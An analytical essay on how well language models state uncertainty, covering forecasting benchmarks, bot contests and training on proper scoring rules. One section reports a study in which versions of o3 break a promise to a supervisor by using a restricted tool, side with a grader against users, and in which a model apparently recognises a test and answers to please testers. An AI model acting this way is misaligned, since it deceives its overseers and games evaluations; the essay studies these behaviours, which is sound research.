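QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko released in April 2026, has 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. An automated pipeline generated the questions from news articles. About a quarter concern business, finance or technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. One is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. The 11 models tested had knowledge cutoffs before September 2025, so they couldn't have learned the answers in training.

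At least one question seems to need only memory, though. It asks how much climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on 300 billion dollars in November 2024.

Each model gave 90% intervals in three settings. In the first it saw only the question, and in the second it also got some background. In the third it could search about 320,000 news articles, as many times as it liked, before answering. The prompt for this last setting called the model a "calibrated forecasting assistant" and told it to use wide intervals if it found nothing relevant. These are the results with search for eight of the models:

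| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached 90%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it could easily explain which of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 ranked higher.

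If forecasting errors followed a normal distribution, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals should have been about 1.3 times as wide and DeepSeek v3.2's about 1.9 times as wide. Real errors probably include more extreme misses than a normal distribution would produce, so the intervals may have needed to be even wider.

### Information, effort and wording

Background generally improved coverage, and Qin and Andriushchenko report that search improved it further, mostly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But in their figures, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with search than with background alone at any level of reasoning effort. Perhaps the articles increased these models' confidence more than their accuracy.

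They varied reasoning effort for four models in the background setting. The second figure in each cell is the average interval score on the logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 7.43 | 78.4%, 6.97 | 76.0%, 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 7.45 | 69.7%, 7.05 | 72.6%, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 8.35 | 71.4%, 8.12 | 72.7%, 7.80 |
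| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, 8.62 | not available | 65.0%, 8.29 |

More reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.5, whose coverage rose by 7 points. The changes for GPT-5.1 are small enough to be mostly noise. The highest coverage in the table is still almost 12 points below the target.

The wording of the request affected coverage about as much as effort did for Opus 4.5. When the prompt asked for an interval without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% instead of 75.3%, and Opus 4.6's was 67.0% instead of 73.6%. A range without a stated confidence level can't be miscalibrated in the usual sense, because there is no stated rate to compare with its coverage. But models offer such ranges without being asked. Asked to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, and a reader can't tell whether "plausible" means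 70% or 95%.

Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. They widened their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough, and the gap between stated and actual coverage grew with the level. The small models on FermiEval differed in that their coverage hardly changed with the level.

### Large quantities and hard questions

Coverage fell as the true value grew. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging the scale of large quantities.

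That is probably right, but grouping questions by the true value exaggerates the effect. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a forecaster gives the honest 90% interval, 5 to 95, on every question. Among the questions whose answer turned out to be above 90, only half the intervals contain it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does badly on the questions with the largest answers, because that group includes the answers that were unexpectedly high. The benchmark's answers differ by many powers of ten, far more than most forecasting errors, so this exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Grouping by the model's median forecast would remove the exaggeration.

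Splitting the results by how many rounds of searching a model did is cleaner, because the model decides this before anyone knows the answer. Coverage was about 86% after one round and 65% after five. This is probably because models search more on hard questions and don't widen their intervals enough for the extra difficulty, not because searching causes misses. But the figures pool all the models, so part of the drop could come from less calibrated models searching more.

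For every model, intervals tended to be wider when the error, measured from the interval's midpoint to the truth, was larger, with both width and error divided by the true value. The researchers take this as a sign that models adjust somewhat to difficulty. But dividing both by the same number can produce such a trend by itself. A model could answer "100 to 200" every time. If the truth is 50, the width and the error are both twice the true value. If the truth is 300, they are a third and a half of it. Relative width and relative error tend to rise together even though the interval never changes. I would need to see the trend with both divided by something known in advance, such as the median forecast, before giving it much weight.

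### Why coverage and the interval score disagree

Coverage ignores the width of the intervals and the size of the misses, so it can rank models in the opposite order to the interval score. Here are three invented forecasters, scored on the logarithmic scale at the 90% level:

| Forecaster | Upper end divided by lower end | Coverage | Size of each miss | Average score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
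| A | 2 | 80% | Factor of 10 | 9.9 |
| B | 2 | 70% | Factor of 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 10 | 90% | Factor of 1.2 | 2.7 |

B has the lowest coverage but the best score, because its intervals are narrow and its misses are small. C's coverage matches the target exactly, but its score suffers because its intervals are five times as wide as B's in relative terms. A rarely misses, but its misses are so large that they outweigh everything else in its score.

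Real models can also score better despite lower coverage. With search, Opus 4.6 had lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (73.6% against 75.3%) but a better score (7.00 against 7.32, where lower is better). GPT-5.1 also scored better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage. Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on both measures, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to wide intervals that still missed the truth.

A few large mistakes can decide such comparisons. The recorded answer to the climate finance question is 300, in billions of dollars. A model that gave its interval in dollars would miss by a factor of about a billion, for a penalty of roughly 414. Over 1,000 questions, this one mistake would add 0.41 to the average score, more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but would lower coverage by only 0.1 percentage points. Unit mistakes could also explain some of the very poor scores on large quantities,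 where Gemini 3 Pro averaged 23.7.

Coverage shows whether stated 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. The score is better for choosing between forecasters, unless a few enormous misses largely determine it.

### Newer models and financial returns

In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in October 2026. Each day their system read news from 125 websites and wrote questions about events whose outcomes would be known the next day. They scored answers to numeric questions with a relative form of the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of several intervals, and lower is better. They ran each model in several harnesses, the software that lets a model search and reason in steps. The table compares ReAct, a simple harness, with their own, which separates searching from predicting and reuses lessons from earlier forecasts.

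| Model | ReAct | Chen and colleagues' harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.913 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.915 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.848 | 0.835 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.106 | 0.900 |

The harness can affect a score more than the model does. In a third harness, MiroFlow, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.152, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was nearly the same as with ReAct. A few very large misses could explain that score.

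Chen and colleagues say that their system's intervals faithfully reflect the evidence it gathered, but the scores can't establish this. A system that finds better information will score better even if its intervals are as overconfident as before, and the scores don't show how often the intervals contained the truth.

Finance would be a useful place to measure coverage, since traders use stated uncertainty to decide how much to bet. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, July 2026) asks models for an 80% interval for a stock's return from a set time of day to 15:55, using only information available at the start of that period. It grades the answers with the interval score.

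Ghosh and Devarakonda have so far run only a pilot of 33 forecasts, for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia shares on 15 January 2025, with older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They list coverage of 81 to 83% for the morning forecasts, but each model made only three of those, so its coverage could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. GPT-4o's overall figure of 83% is also impossible, because it made nine forecasts, and seven hits would be 78% and eight 89%. These figures therefore can't be the share of intervals that contained the return. Ghosh and Devarakonda present the pilot as a check that their software works and say that it isn't statistically conclusive. Even with correct figures, three technology stocks on one day would amount to much less than three independent tests, since they tend to move together.

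### Contests with professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as professional forecasters. On numeric questions, they give a whole probability distribution. In the spring 2026 contest, which covered events from January to May, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten bots, which it had picked by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer.

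In the table, a positive score means that the bots did better:

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |

On numeric questions, the models went from losing heavily to leading narrowly in about a year. The spring figure rests on only 21 questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into it. Over all 99 questions, the professionals led by 1.25 points, which could be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points in the next contest.

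These scores compare bots with people on the same questions, but like the interval score, they combine knowledge with calibration, so a team that knows more can win with distributions that are somewhat too narrow. They are also team scores. On numeric questions, Metaculus averages the members' distributions, and the average is wide whenever the members disagree. If one bot is sure the answer is between 10 and 12 million and another is sure it is between 14 and 16 million, their average covers both ranges. A team of ten overconfident bots can therefore be reasonably cautious. Individual bots did less well. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four did.

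Also, language models don't always write the bots' distributions themselves. According to its maker, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, builds its distributions from percentiles and combines several runs. These distributions are closer to ranges computed from a model's outputs than to ranges the model stated.

### Miscalibrated or dishonest?

If a model's 90% intervals contain the truth 75% of the time, that is evidence of miscalibration but not, by itself, of dishonesty. The model's internal state may support the intervals it states, or it may support wider ones, in which case the stated intervals misreport its uncertainty. Distinguishing these cases requires some measurement of the internal state, such as the model's token probabilities.

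A proper score doesn't change this, because it encourages honesty only in a forecaster who is trying to score well. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt asks for a 90% interval without mentioning penalties for width or misses. They calculate the score after the model has answered and don't use it to update the model. A model that had never encountered the interval score would have no particular incentive to optimise for it.

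It would also be odd to describe the narrow intervals as a way to raise the score, since they lower it. If an incentive shaped them, it more likely came from earlier training, for instance from raters who preferred precise-sounding answers. The tests can't confirm or rule that out.

The makers of contest bots compete for prizes. Metaculus offers $50,000 a season and scores forecasts with proper scoring rules, so a maker who notices that a bot's distributions are too narrow has good reason to widen them. But this incentive applies to the maker, and the underlying language model may remain as overconfident as before. To reward the model itself, a developer would have to train it on the score. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the logarithmic interval score as the reward.

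## Do language models trained on such rewards report honestly or play to the score?

Training a language model on a proper score can greatly improve its ranges but still leave them far too narrow. The most detailed experiment on quantities uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is strictly proper for whole distributions. Even when such training works well, the results don't show whether the model has learned to report its uncertainty or to give whatever answer scores best, because a strictly proper score makes the two the same.

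### Rewarding a set of answers

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, had a model answer each question 12 times with a single number and treated the 12 answers as its distribution. If the $K$ answers are $p_1$ to $p_K$ and the truth is $y$, the set earns

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{\ell}|p_k-p_\ell|.$$

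This is the negative CRPS, so higher is better. The first term rewards answers for being close to the truth, and the second for being far from each other.

The training algorithm needs a separate reward for each answer, so Park and colleagues give each one the difference between the score of the full set and the score of the set without it. In their example, the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The full set scores −0.89. Without the 8 it would score −1.25, and without the 3 it would score −1.00. The 8 gets a reward of 0.36 and the 3 only 0.11, even though the 3 is closer to the truth, because the 8 is the only answer above 5.

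They compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write the correct number, and with reinforcement learning that penalizes each answer by its squared error. Under squared error, a model scores best by always giving the average of its belief. In one artificial task, half the outcomes at a particular input cluster around 0 and half around −1.2, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.19. The model would score best there by always answering −0.6, a value that hardly ever occurs.

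In the five real tasks, Qwen3-4B predicted the running time of a GPU program, the memory a Python program uses, and three chemical properties of molecules. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the model's answers to the same question. The last column gives the average absolute error for the two programming tasks and the root mean square error for the three molecule tasks.

| Task | Spread, fine-tuning | Spread, squared-error reward | Spread, CRPS reward | Error, CRPS reward |
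|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (milliseconds) | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Memory (bytes) | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 | 29,100 |
| Solubility in water (log scale) | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy (kcal/mol) | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity (log scale) | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 | 0.776 |

The squared-error reward removed almost all the spread in the answers on the memory task, as the theory predicts. The CRPS reward kept some spread on all five tasks and gave the lowest error of the three methods on each.

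Park and colleagues then computed 90% intervals from the answers. On average over the five tasks, coverage differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 with fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. But they calculated these figures after a correction that rescales each method's spread to fit its past errors. The 3-point figure is therefore good evidence that the CRPS-trained model spreads its answers more on harder questions, but not that the spread was the right size before the correction.

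The table suggests the spread of the model's answers was much too small. If the truth came from the same distribution as those answers, the error would be about as large as the spread, but it is between 3 and 8 times the spread for the molecules and almost 100 times for memory. For lipophilicity, the error is six times the spread, so if the errors were normally distributed, an uncorrected 90% interval would contain the truth only about a fifth of the time.

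Another of their measurements supports this. During training on running times, the CRPS reward raised the share of questions where the truth lay between the lowest and highest of the 12 answers from 38% to 54%. If the truth came from the same distribution as the answers, this share would be about 85%, because the truth would be equally likely to take any of the 13 positions when we sort all 13 numbers, and 11 of those positions are between the lowest and highest answers.

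### Why a strictly proper score left the answers too narrow

The reward sees only 12 answers and not the model's whole distribution. Park and colleagues point out that this makes the second term too small on average, by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. We can work out how much that matters. For a threshold $x$, let $G$ be the honest probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and $F$ the probability that one of the model's answers is. The average penalty adds up

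$$F(1-G) + G(1-F) - \frac{K-1}{K}\,F(1-F)$$

over all thresholds. It is smallest at

$$F = \frac12 + \frac{K}{K-1}\Bigl(G-\frac12\Bigr),$$

or at 0 or 1 where this formula goes beyond them. With 12 answers, the best-paid distribution leaves out the lowest 4% and the highest 4% of the honest one, and a 90% interval taken from it has 82.5% coverage. With four answers, coverage would be 67.5%. Dividing the second term by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$ would remove the bias.

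That effect is too small to explain errors six times the spread. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which probably adds to the effect. Park and colleagues see the division as an advantage because they needn't adjust the reward for tasks with different units. But when the truth lies in the middle of a group's answers, the answers' rewards differ little, so the division magnifies the differences. For a large group of normally distributed answers, a truth in the middle gets more than four times the weight of one far outside. Truths in the middle favour a narrower spread, so the division should narrow the answers further.

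Memorisation could matter even more. Each programming task had 6,000 training examples, and a full run of 300 steps with 256 questions per step goes through them about 13 times. Each question has one fixed answer, and as Park and colleagues note, the best distribution for a fixed answer is a single point at the truth. A model that has partly memorised the training answers therefore gets a higher reward for narrower distributions on those questions, and it may give equally narrow ones on new questions that it finds much harder. Park and colleagues' results don't separate these causes.

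On running times, the CRPS-trained model had a worse CRPS than the fine-tuned one (0.339 against 0.307, where lower is better), although its typical answer was more accurate. Park and colleagues attribute the worse score to the model's narrower spread and a few difficult examples, and report that it beats the fine-tuned model when the worst 2% are excluded. They treat the result as a peculiarity of that dataset, but those are the examples where an overly narrow distribution harms the score most, so excluding them hides the effect of the narrow spread.

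### Stated distributions

The models in that experiment never write a range. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to write a whole distribution. The model reads two versions of a GPU program and gives a probability for each of eight bins, from much slower to much faster. It earns 1 point if its most likely bin is right, plus 1 minus either a Brier penalty or a CRPS penalty. The honest distribution is the best report with either penalty, because it minimises the penalty in expectation and also maximises the chance of earning the first point.

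Before training, the average gap between the model's confidence in its chosen bin and its accuracy was 0.44. Training with only a point for the right bin reduced the gap by 0.03. Adding the CRPS penalty left the reduction at 0.03, while adding the Brier penalty instead raised it to 0.11. The Brier penalty also produced the better ranking of programs, although Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do so because it gives partial credit for near misses.

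The size of the incentives may explain this. Suppose a model's own estimate gives two neighbouring bins a 50% chance each, but it reports certainty in one. This raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.25 but its expected CRPS penalty by only 0.036, because Khan and colleagues average the CRPS over seven thresholds and the false report affects just one. Choosing the right bin earns a full point, so the CRPS penalty adds little incentive to report honestly.

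Before training, predictions with higher confidence mostly had smaller errors. After training with a reward only for choosing the right bin, the model was often confident about programs whose speed it got badly wrong. Adding the Brier penalty made the link between higher confidence and smaller errors stronger than before training, but a gap of about 0.34 between confidence and accuracy remained. All three rewards increased the average distance between the chosen bin's speedup and the measured speedup. Khan and colleagues don't report coverage, though anyone could compute intervals from the bins.

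Researchers have also used the interval score and pinball loss to train different kinds of system. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses the interval score to train a model that analyses tables of data. The reward has five other parts, including one for width and one for coverage. An extra penalty for width makes the best-scoring interval narrower. If that penalty equals the width term already in the interval score, the best "90% interval" has only 80% coverage, and the other parts must raise it back to 90%. Park and colleagues tried the pinball loss on a separate component that outputs quantiles directly. Its error on lipophilicity was 0.920, compared with 0.776 for the model trained with the CRPS reward, but they don't report the component's coverage.

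### One honest report, five different forecasters

Single probabilities show more clearly that a strictly proper score doesn't determine what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once with each of five strictly proper scores. They left out GRPO's division. An honest forecaster would give the same probabilities under all five scores, but the trained models differed on 965 new questions:

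| Score used as the reward | Calibration error (low is good) | Brier penalty (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The two beta scores weight errors differently depending on where they fall on the probability scale, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%. Its penalty for reporting 55% when the chance is 45% is about 300 times its penalty for reporting 15% when the chance is 5%. The Brier score penalises both errors equally. Fewer than 30% of the events in this test happened, so low probabilities mattered a lot, which may be why calibration improved so little with Beta(8,8).

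The comparison has one training run per score, and small differences between the logarithmic and Brier models changed when Turtel and colleagues repeated those runs. Some models also wrote about seven times as much as others. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if training mostly corrects the errors that the score penalizes most. The score can shape a model's reports without any attempt to game it.

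Practical adjustments can also make the highest-scoring report differ slightly from the honest one. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, limits the logarithmic penalty by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so "one in a thousand" and "impossible" earn the same reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an optional term that keeps stated confidence away from the ends of the scale, which could lead a model that is rightly certain to understate its confidence. Turtel and colleagues left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because it makes the best report a compromise between an honest forecast and the model's forecast before training. Park and colleagues kept that penalty, with a small weight.

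### Why good behaviour in training is ambiguous

If training succeeds completely, a model gives 90% intervals with 90% coverage and the lowest possible interval score. It might have learned to work out its 5% and 95% quantiles and report them, or to work out which answer the grader (the program that computes the reward) would reward most and report that. Either way, it says the city's population is "10 to 15 million" and receives the same reward. Training therefore can't favour one over the other, and more test questions of the same kind can't show which one the model learned.

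With probability ranges, honest and reward-seeking models give different answers even during training. If the reward is a Brier penalty for the range's midpoint plus a penalty for its width, an honest model reports "50 to 70%" and a reward-seeking one reports "exactly 60%". Training favours the second answer because it avoids the width penalty, so good scores under this reward would be evidence against honesty.

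In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two motives, though they studied coding and honesty rather than ranges. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

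They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. All the documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to copy. It also matters that the two parties disagree, because in earlier trials, when the documents gave only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

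In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts for each figure:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

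The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

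To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. It also gave a gap of 86 points for a model trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured the grader, and the versions of o3 without safety training may behave differently from the released model.

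Training on the interval score does not itself push a model towards seeking reward, because under a strictly proper score, reward-seeking earns no more reward than honesty. But a model may have learned to track its grader on other tasks, where doing so raised its reward. Training on intervals would not then train it to stop.

### Tests that could tell the cases apart

The most direct test is to change the penalty while asking for the same interval. For example, the prompt could still ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles but state a penalty of 4 for each unit of a miss, instead of the 20 that matches those quantiles. An honest model would give the same interval as before, while a reward-seeking one would switch to its 25% and 75% quantiles. If its belief is normally distributed, "10 to 15 million" would shrink to about "11.5 to 13.5 million".

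But a prompt is a weak way to run this test. A cooperative model might reasonably take the new penalty as a sign of what the user wants. A model might also recognise the test and give the answer it expects the testers to prefer, as Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 do when a prompt described a grader whose preferences conflicted with users'. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents would work better. One copy of the model could learn from them that graders apply a penalty of 4 per unit and another that the penalty is 100, while both learn that users want true 5% and 95% quantiles. Neither Park and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report a test of this kind. The closest is by Kalai and colleagues, who announced penalties for wrong answers, but the commercial models they tested were not known to have been trained on that score.

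Another test compares the interval a model writes with the spread of its own answers. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's written intervals were narrower than that spread, but nobody had trained the model on their score. They also specify that if a model recalls different things on different runs, its belief is the average over runs, so the written interval should match the pooled answers rather than those of a single run.

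Park and colleagues' models would be ideal for this test, since training has already shaped the spread of their answers. Someone would only have to ask them for a 90% interval in words, which Park and colleagues don't report doing. A mismatch between the interval and the spread would still need careful interpretation, because training can narrow a model's answers more than the evidence warrants, as it apparently did here. A written interval wider than the spread could then be the more honest of the two. The probes Sarfati and colleagues used are a related test for single confidence figures.

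A model's 50% interval should also sit inside its 90% interval. If it doesn't, the two intervals can't come from a single distribution. This can easily happen when each quantile is penalized separately. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which predicts how often a model's attempts at a maths problem will succeed using 11 outputs, each with its own pinball loss. Nothing in that loss prevents the predicted 40% quantile from being higher than the predicted 50% quantile.

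Passing this check proves little, since a model could always make its 50% interval 0.41 times as wide as its 90% one, which is the right ratio for a normal distribution, even when its belief is skewed. A harder test is to train a model only on 90% intervals and then ask it for 50% and 99% ones. The model should manage this if it consults a distribution, but not if it has only learned how wide a "90% interval" usually is. The published results on different confidence levels, from Epstein and colleagues and from Qin and Andriushchenko, concern models that neither group had trained on intervals.

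Measuring coverage separately by topic and difficulty can reveal a learned habit that doesn't show up in overall coverage. Suppose half the questions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half with a standard deviation of 3. A model that always extends its interval 3.85 units on each side of its best guess has 90% coverage overall, but almost 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones. Its average interval score is 10.5, compared with 8.3 for honest intervals (lower is better). Enough training on the score should therefore eventually correct the habit.

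Park and colleagues found that the spread of trained models' answers tracked the size of the error best under the CRPS reward, and Khan and colleagues found the same for confidence under the Brier penalty. Both results suggest that the models learned something about individual questions and not just a typical width. But Park and colleagues average their coverage figures over the five tasks and don't break them down by difficulty.

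Unfamiliar domains are a harder test, because calibration learned on one set of questions need not carry over to another. Damani and colleagues' model, which gives single confidence figures, was much less well calibrated outside its training task. Park and colleagues' artificial task could test this very cleanly for quantities, because they know the true distribution of outcomes at every input and tested the model beyond its training range of −6 to 6. Outside that range, the CRPS-trained model followed the general trend better than the other language models did. But Park and colleagues report only errors and rank correlations for this task, which can't show whether the model's answers also spread out as inputs moved further from the training range.
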